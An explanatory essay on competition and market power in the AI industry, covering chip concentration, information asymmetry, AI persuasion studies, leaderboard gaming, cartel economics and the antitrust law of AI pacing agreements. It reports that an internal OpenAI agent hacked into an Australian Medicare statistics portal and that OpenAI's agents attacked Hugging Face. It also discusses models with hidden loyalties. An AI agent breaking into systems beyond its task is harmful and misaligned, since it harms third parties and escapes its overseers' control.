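The threat to cut off Cursor was weak. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying OpenAI's models handled about 5% of the tool's traffic. Developers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its models in Cursor.

OpenAI let the November date pass and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections against misuse of its models' output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned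 Grok Build access to its models* (The Standard, 2026).

Nobody outside the companies knows why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a suggestion from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. If TechCrunch is right, OpenAI and SpaceX needed each other's business too much to keep fighting. SpaceX still controls access to Cursor's customers and could use it to favour its own Grok models, although it says it will keep supporting other companies' models.

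Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that the site has more than three million models and 18 million developers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Critics replied that Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware. Outsiders would find this hard to prove, because poor performance on a rival's chip might only mean that engineers had spent less time on that chip.

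Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. A wider investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, is also under way.

That investigation also covers Nvidia's 2025 deal to license technology from Groq, a chip start-up, and hire its engineers. According to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, investigators have explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. When chips are scarce, a promise of extra supply could attract customers that a better networking product would not. The department has not accused Nvidia of anything,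 and the inquiry may end without a case.

### Competing models, concentrated chips

OpenAI's threat to Cursor was weak because other companies sell similar models. Buyers of chips and chipmaking equipment have far fewer suppliers to choose from. Akimitsu compares the layers of the AI industry using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

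| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, by usage | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators (the main processors) | about 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

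Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, but a share of 86% contributes 86² = 7,396 on its own.

The figure for models is the least certain. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one account, so it over-represents developers who compare models. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made up about 66% of activity there in July 2026. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, which implies an HHI of at least 4,761 if the two companies count as one supplier. The OpenRouter and spending figures are more than two years apart and measure different things, so they don't show that the market became less concentrated.

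Other evidence does suggest that no developer has locked in a lead. OpenAI was clearly ahead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4. Anthropic briefly held first place in a popular ranking in March 2024, and Google took it in August before OpenAI won it back. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, users could be expected to prefer the top model's answer to the second's only about 55% of the time. They also report that the cost of a given amount of OpenAI's output had fallen by 92% in under 20 months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A developer that raised its prices sharply would therefore soon lose customers who could manage with a slightly older model.

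Competition among AI developers can make AI cheap, but it does not reduce the power of chip suppliers. If five developers compete away one another's profits while all buying from one chipmaker, the chipmaker can keep much of what customers pay.

How a supplier could use that power depends partly on its share of its customers' costs. If an input makes up 20% of a product's cost, a 10% rise in the input's price adds 2% to that cost. Accelerators are a large part of the cost of training a model, so their price matters a great deal. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large price rise would barely be noticeable. But a chipmaker that needs gallium can't make the chip without it. China produces about 99% of the world's raw gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States.

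Nvidia's challengers include Google, which designs processors with Broadcom, and AMD, which has signed large deals with several AI developers. If they succeed, buyers will have a real choice of accelerator. But the most advanced rival chips also need ASML's machines and, mostly, TSMC's packaging, so the supply of both would stay as concentrated as it is now. Akimitsu thinks competition law can't reach ASML and TSMC because they are foreign. Even for domestic firms, US law does not forbid a monopoly won with a better product. A second source of the machines or packaging would probably have to come from a government or company willing to spend many years and a great deal of money building it.

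## How does control of information become power?

People who lack information often don't know what they are missing, so control over information is harder to notice than control over chip production, where buyers know who makes nearly all the chips.

A restaurant owner may know her kitchen has rats when her customers do not. The owner of the town's only newspaper can decide whether readers hear about it. A restaurant that can call in 27 inspectors and post only the best score on its door controls the measure customers use to judge it.

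### Knowing what others do not

George Akerlof's 1970 article on "lemons", or bad used cars, is the standard account of asymmetric information, where one side of a deal knows more than the other. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good, half are lemons, and only the owners know which. A good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer. A lemon is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $7,000, the average value to a buyer, so nobody will sell a good car. Buyers work this out, so the price falls to $4,000 or less and only lemons sell. For each good car left unsold, the owner and a buyer miss out on a combined gain of $2,000. If a share *p* of the cars is good, buyers will pay up to 4,000 + 6,000*p* dollars, so good cars sell only when *p* is at least two-thirds.

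In this example, sellers' private knowledge of their cars gives them little power, because buyers know that they are ignorant and can refuse to buy. Those refusals hurt the owners of good cars most. Knowledge brings power when the other side can't refuse the deal or doesn't realise how much it doesn't know.

An estate agent usually knows better than her client what a house could sell for, but she gains little from a higher price. If she keeps 1.5% of the sale price, another $10,000 earns her $150. In a 2008 study of nearly 100,000 house sales near Chicago, Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found that agents selling their own homes waited about nine and a half days longer than clients with similar houses and got 3.7% more. Agents' houses may be nicer in ways the data don't capture. But the gap was larger on streets with varied houses, where the neighbours' sale prices were a poorer guide, and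 this fits better with agents using their information advantage than with their owning nicer houses.

AI developers have a similar advantage over governments. They can run a model internally for months before release, while outsiders have no access to test it. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

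| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government mailbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, notice the email | 84 |
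| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for most of the first 54 days. It found the intrusion while reviewing billions of agent runs, a search it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI controlled only the delay between recording the breach and sending the email, which was at least 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the choice of mailbox, although his officials took nine days to tell his office about the email.

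The breach did little harm. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the government depended on OpenAI to find and report the breach, and staff worried that the company would announce it before they were ready. Although there is no evidence that OpenAI meant to hide anything, the government might never have found out if it had.

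A company can keep officials ignorant by withholding information or by sending a regulator more documents than its staff can read.

### Deciding what others see

A government that wants to keep a scandal out of the news has to silence every outlet that knows about it. Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat worked out in 2006 what this would cost. Suppose a scoop is worth $10 million to an outlet that publishes it alone. If there is only one outlet, the government can buy its silence for $10 million, in cash or favours. If there are five, each knows that the other four have agreed to stay quiet and that it would have the scoop to itself if it published. Each therefore demands the full $10 million, and silence costs $50 million. If one owner then buys all five outlets, the price falls back to $10 million, so additional outlets protect readers only if they have independent owners.

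Economists speak of media capture when the press comes under the control of the people it should watch. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept careful records of his bribes. In 2004 John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that he had paid the typical owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as the typical politician. He didn't bother to bribe Canal N, a small cable channel with few subscribers. In September 2000 Canal N broadcast a video of Montesinos bribing a congressman, and Fujimori's government fell within months.

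Control of a channel matters more if it changes how people act. Fox News, a conservative US cable channel, started in 1996 and by 2000 was available in about a fifth of the towns that Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied. After adjusting for differences between the towns and their cable systems, they found that the towns that got Fox had voted much like the others before it arrived. From 1996 to 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox shifted about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election decided by George W. Bush's 537-vote margin in Florida.

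This shows that a channel can move votes, but Fox may simply have given viewers the slant they wanted. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2010 that the slant of US newspapers followed their readers' politics and had little to do with who owned them. In local television, however, Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain found that stations that Sinclair, a large broadcaster, bought in 2017 moved their coverage to the right compared with other stations in the same markets, even though they lost a few viewers. Sinclair may have saved money by sharing national stories among its stations, but it was clearly not just following its audience.

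**Google's search monopoly** shows how a company can secure a channel to users without owning their devices. Covington's *DC District Court Finds Google Monopolized Markets for Online Search* (2024) summarises the August 2024 ruling in which Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally monopolised online search and the text advertising that goes with it. Google paid to be the default search engine on most US computers and phones, and it handled around 90% of queries. The judge found that it charged advertisers higher prices than independent competition would produce. Its control over what users saw also let it limit what advertisers knew. The Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a court exhibit, quotes his finding that advertisers had come to receive less information about the searches that triggered their ads.

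Google has appealed, arguing mainly that Apple picked the best product and that nobody has shown it would have chosen a rival without the payments (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). In an experiment that Hunt Allcott and colleagues published in 2025, asking people to actively choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point, which is consistent with Google's argument. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third chose to keep it. Many people seem to prefer Google partly because they have never used anything else for long, and default deals help keep them from trying alternatives.

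The court's 2025 remedies bar exclusive contracts and require Google to share search data with competitors. Google keeps its Chrome browser and may continue paying Apple for default status. The remedies took effect in February 2026, but by May Google had not had to share any data because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies count as competitors. In July, the government asked the appeals court to consider banning these payments for default status (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*).

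Google wants the court to deny AI companies the data because their products did not exist in the period the case covered. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a technical committee disagreed in November about search results, telling the judge that Google could supply them to AI companies while preventing "grounding", in which a chatbot bases its answers on them. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, more than six years after the government sued, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026). The case was about access to users and the price of advertising, and it did not establish that Google slanted its search results.

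### AI assistants as a channel

A search engine usually offers a page of links, while an AI assistant gives one answer and can argue for it. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI models are when instructed to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation about it, and rated it again. Some talked to elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

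The models' advantage seems to have come from volume. They replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. A model held to human speed and length only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner who made more false claims.

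In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by about 21p.

Most of this persuasion wore off. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. One conversation the day before an election might still matter. To have a lasting effect, an assistant would probably have to repeat its message. People's daily use would allow this, but the experiments did not test repetition.

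Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that supply the models could gain power, even if every campaign has equal access to the models. A supplier can decide which positions its model will generate arguments for.

Some governments and owners already shape what assistants tell people. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) collects reported cases and argues that censors can use the same methods developers use to make models safe. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", and chatbots such as DeepSeek refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. China's regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from xAI's Grok that he disagreed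 with, and the model's tone soon shifted. Even Western models censor their answers somewhat when people write in simplified Chinese. Their developers may not have intended this, since it probably happens because so much of the available text has already passed through Chinese censorship.

AI models can persuade people when someone tells them to, and some owners and governments do control what models will say. But neither the experiments nor these cases show whether a developer has deliberately slanted a widely used assistant and changed the beliefs of millions of people. The Chinese models' refusals are easy to spot because anyone can ask about Tiananmen. A hidden loyalty, which would make a model favour someone's interests without users knowing, would be much harder to find. Outsiders don't normally see an assistant's private answers the way a newspaper's rivals can read its front page.

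### Controlling the yardstick

Customers, investors and journalists can't easily judge an AI model, so they rely on rankings. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, became one of the most influential. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into scores. A model that leads its rival by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

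*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the version they chose. Meta tested at least 27 before releasing Llama 4. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and chance typically shifts each measured score by about 10 points (a standard deviation of 10). If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 1,220 on average, a gain of 20 points with no improvement in the model.

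Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is true, but a company that can choose among several noisy scores still benefits, because it can pick the highest.

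Arena's better argument is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky score drifts back towards the true one. It estimates that picking the best of 50 privately tested versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a much larger gain, but its size depends on how much they assumed the versions differ. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena's estimate is probably closer to the gain from luck alone.

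A company that picks the version Arena's visitors like best gains an advantage that more votes don't remove. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second, but the version Meta released ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first replies hadn't addressed companies publishing only their best result.

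Companies can also train on what visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so the result may not carry over to votes by people.

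Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the study's researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, while Arena needs people to trust its rankings. Arena says that any developer may test as many versions as its systems can handle, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. If so, its rules did not favour anyone, but the right to enter 27 versions is still most useful to a company that can afford to build them. Arena has since promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will label the resulting score provisional until the model receives 2,000 fresh votes.

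**FrontierMath**, a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, raised a different concern, because OpenAI funded it and then tested its own model on it. When OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, it reported a score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that nobody had publicly disclosed the funding before that day. The Decoder's article *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* repeats the post's claim that more than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems without knowing of OpenAI's role.

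According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but 50 that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

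There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and its staff denied using them to guide the model's development. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but OpenAI's earlier test had used a different version, more computing power and possibly an easier selection of problems. Epoch was also free to test rival models and publish the results. The case shows a conflict of interest but not that the score was rigged. Epoch's position resembled the boiler inspector's, except that Epoch eventually disclosed publicly who was paying it.

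### Cheaper information

AI may also weaken information monopolies. A used-car buyer can photograph a service record and ask an assistant what the entries mean. A reporter can search 100 pages of government emails in minutes. Easier access to information has reduced such advantages before. The gap that Levitt and Syverson found between estate agents and their clients narrowed as house listings moved online.

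Persuasive AI can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues write that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. They also found that some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate.

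But an assistant can only check a claim against records it can access. It can't look up the scores of Meta's unpublished models, and it couldn't have searched OpenAI's internal logs for the Australian government. At most, it might have spotted the intrusion in the Medicare portal's own records, if those were good enough. Checking also works poorly when the same company provides both the doubtful answer and the second opinion. Someone who suspects one assistant is slanted can ask a competitor's, but this protects her only while the competitors have independent owners and she thinks to ask.

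## How do rival firms sustain collusion, and when is an agreement between them legitimate?

Competitors with separate owners can still act like a single firm. If the three builders in a town agree never to bid below $300,000 for a house, a buyer who compares all three quotes won't find a lower price. Such collusion is explicit if the firms agree on it and tacit if it arises without communication. Either way, each firm could earn more by quietly undercutting the others. No court will enforce an illegal agreement, so the firms have to make cheating unprofitable themselves.

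### When cheating doesn't pay

Economists model collusion as a repeated game, in which the same firms face the same choice every period. Suppose *n* identical firms share a monopoly profit of 100 a period, so each gets 100/*n*. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 100 for one period. The others then find out, all the firms compete from then on, and profits fall to zero.

Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the present value of next period's dollar. If *δ* is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today and a dollar the period after is worth 81 cents. A dollar in every period, starting now, is worth 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 1/(1 − *δ*), or $10 in this case. Collusion therefore holds when

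(100/*n*) × 1/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 100, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Small groups collude more easily because each member has more to lose. A firm that cheats gives up a profit of 50 each period in a cartel of two, but only 10 in a cartel of ten.

Collusion also depends on how much firms value future profits, and they value them less when their market may not last. Five firms with a discount factor of 0.95 can collude. If there is also a 20% chance each period that a new invention eliminates their market, their effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and they can no longer sustain the cartel.

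Visible prices help cartels by exposing firms that cheat. If the other firms take two periods to notice the cheating, the cheat collects 100 twice and the condition becomes *δ*² ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With five firms, *δ* must then be at least about 0.89 instead of 0.8. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual suppliers charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers. Svend Albæk and colleagues found that prices rose by 15–20% within a year, probably because suppliers could see one another's discounts.

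A cartel can last if the condition holds, but one may not form. Patient firms may compete anyway, and firms with different costs may never agree on a price.

In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, a firm that sees the market price fall can't tell whether demand is weak or a rival has cheated. If cartel members always blamed demand, they could cheat without being punished. They must therefore respond to any sharp fall with a price war of limited length, even though nobody in the model actually cheats. Porter had found a similar pattern in an 1880s railway cartel that carried grain east from Chicago, where rates repeatedly collapsed and recovered. A price war therefore doesn't prove that a cartel has ended, because the threat of such wars may be what deters members from cheating.

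### The lysine cartel

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to pig and poultry feed. Until 1991 a few Japanese and Korean companies made nearly all of it. Then Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), a US grain processor, opened a lysine plant in Illinois, the world's largest, and the US price roughly halved, to less than 70 cents a pound.

In June 1992 executives from ADM and two Japanese producers, Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko, met at a hotel in Mexico City and agreed to raise the price of lysine. Two Korean producers joined them, and by the end of the year the price was about $1 a pound. But the companies had not agreed how much each would sell. Each had a reason to sell more at the new price, and in 1993 the price slumped again.

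That October Michael Andreas, ADM's vice-chairman, met an Ajinomoto executive in Irvine, California. Andreas warned that ADM had enough spare capacity to flood the market and would use it unless it got a larger share. The producers then agreed on annual tonnages as well as prices, and reported their monthly sales to an Ajinomoto official. They planned that a company above its quota at the end of the year would buy lysine from one below its quota, which would cancel most of the gain from overselling. They also set up a trade association with fake agendas to explain why they kept meeting.

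The lysine cartel had few members, a standard product, regular sales figures and a believable threat. It failed because Mark Whitacre, who ran ADM's lysine business, was recording it. He had falsely told ADM that a Japanese saboteur was contaminating the plant. That claim brought in the FBI, and in November 1992 Whitacre told an agent about the price-fixing. He taped meetings for more than two years before the FBI raided ADM in June 1995.

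ADM pleaded guilty in 1996 and paid a $100 million fine, a US antitrust record at the time, with $70 million for lysine and $30 million for citric acid. Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko paid $10 million each. The European Commission fined the five producers about €110 million in 2000. Andreas went to prison, and so did Whitacre, who had embezzled at least $9 million from ADM while working for the FBI. The investigators got their case largely by luck, since they might never have met Whitacre without the sabotage story.

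### How much do cartels overcharge?

An overcharge is the gap between the cartel's price and the price competition would have produced. Nobody observes the competitive price. If lysine would have cost 70 cents without the cartel, a price of $1 was an overcharge of 43%. But 70 cents may have been an unsustainably low price caused by ADM's battle for customers. If the normal price was 90 cents, the overcharge was only 11%. Experts in the lysine litigation argued over this point.

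John Connor, an economist who collected estimates for hundreds of cartels, reported in 2014 a median overcharge of 23% and a mean of 49%. A few extreme cases raise the mean. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni objected that Connor had combined estimates of very different quality. After correcting for likely errors and bias, they put both the mean and the median at about 16%. US sentencing guidelines assume a gain of 10%. All the estimates come from known cartels, and those that stayed secret may differ.

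### Colluding through a common supplier

The lysine producers had to meet in hotels and rely on a trusted official to collect their figures. A software company could do much of the same job for landlords. RealPage, based in Texas, sells software that recommends a rent for each flat. Its customers supplied confidential data on occupancy, lease lengths and the rents tenants actually paid, which the software pooled and used to advise competing landlords.

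In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and later added six large landlords as defendants. The government alleged that landlords shared their data with RealPage knowing that competitors did the same, and that RealPage designed its software to discourage rent cuts. Landlords could set the software to accept recommendations automatically, and RealPage's advisers pressed them to accept the others. Landlords did not have to contact each other, and each had less reason to fear that a nearby competitor would start a price war. RealPage replied that landlords could reject its advice and that the software sometimes recommended lower rents.

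Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found some evidence for both accounts. Buildings that used such software adjusted rents to the market faster, cutting them more in a downturn and raising them more in a boom. But the overall pattern fitted coordination better than competition, and they estimated that coordination added about $25 to the monthly rent of an affected flat. In December 2024, President Biden's economic advisers estimated about $70, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

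RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying a fine to the government or admitting wrongdoing. The terms bar its software from using competitors' confidential data to set current rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old, and those models may not estimate price effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also change features that held rents up, accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government's case against landlords. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the government proposed a similar settlement with Pinnacle, a property manager, in September 2026, after earlier deals with RealPage and four landlords.

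US appeals courts have ruled differently on pricing software for casino hotels. The Ninth Circuit rejected a claim about Las Vegas in 2025, while the Third Circuit revived one about Atlantic City in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) argues that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' confidential data. This test would miss programs that learn to keep prices high without sharing data.

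### An agreement to slow down

Landlords and lysine makers had no public purpose for limiting competition, but AI developers say they might have one. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that safety work needed time to catch up. He also cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

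He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives examples of what companies might limit: the computing power used in training, the kinds of training, and the use of AI to improve AI. Companies might also agree that once a model can break into software at a certain success rate, it must pass set safety tests before they develop it further.

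An AI developer that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers to players who would all gain from cooperating but are each tempted to defect. An open letter in 2023 asked every developer to pause for six months, and none did.

The repeated-game condition suggests that a slowdown would be harder to sustain than a price cartel. A company that cheats on price is assumed to gain 100 once, but a company that secretly trains a much better model might keep its lead. If it could gain 100 in every later period, no discount factor would make restraint more profitable. The other companies would have to catch the breach before it became profitable, or a government would have to punish it.

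*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the firm commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold also help prove that competitors made an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on the subject, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a bare agreement between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, which means they will not consider a justification.

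| How a pause would work | Risk under US antitrust law | Main practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Low, because there is no agreement | Competitors may carry on |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test can stop another's work |
| The companies sign a joint pact | High, and possibly illegal per se | Members may cheat |
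| A statute requires companies to stop | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Legislators may act too late |

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids led to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. Still, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

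Some lawyers are more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run. He says the law also protects a restriction that is necessary to a legitimate joint project. This defence works better for companies whose joint work on safety tests delays model releases than for companies that simply agree to slow down.

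EU law prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", but it allows an exception when an agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because the savings in energy and pollution far exceeded the extra cost to buyers. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. A pacing agreement between AI developers could keep harmful products off the market, as the washing-machine makers did, but also hold back better ones, as the carmakers did, because the models it delays could be both more dangerous and more useful.

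### Exemptions and objections

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered that companies don't need to wait for one. Both could be right, because sharing a warning about an attack is different from agreeing on a release date. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that a 2014 statement by the US agencies already offers reassurance to companies that share technical data on cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development.

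Congress has considered going further. A July bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

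None of these efforts had produced an exemption for a slowdown by mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the views of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One panellist warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

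The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also suspicious of calls for an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption are asking for "barriers to entry". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that developers have enough reason to fix unsafe models on their own, because nobody will buy a dangerous product. His argument fails where the harm falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face in the July attack.

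Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September, claiming that an illegal agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down by itself. Much of their evidence is public statements by executives endorsing Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. That is weak evidence of a binding agreement, although evidence of secret talks could strengthen the case. The subscribers may also struggle to show what they lost. Legal 500 reports that another judge dismissed consumers' claims against Google because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed.

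**Who gains** from a slowdown depends on its terms. A limit on only the most advanced models would let weaker competitors catch up, while a limit on everyone's rate of progress would preserve the current ranking. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently ahead. All the participating firms could save money by training less, even if they never discussed prices. None of this proves that Amodei is insincere, since a leader who fears an accident would probably propose much the same. The public would also gain if the extra time prevented a disaster.

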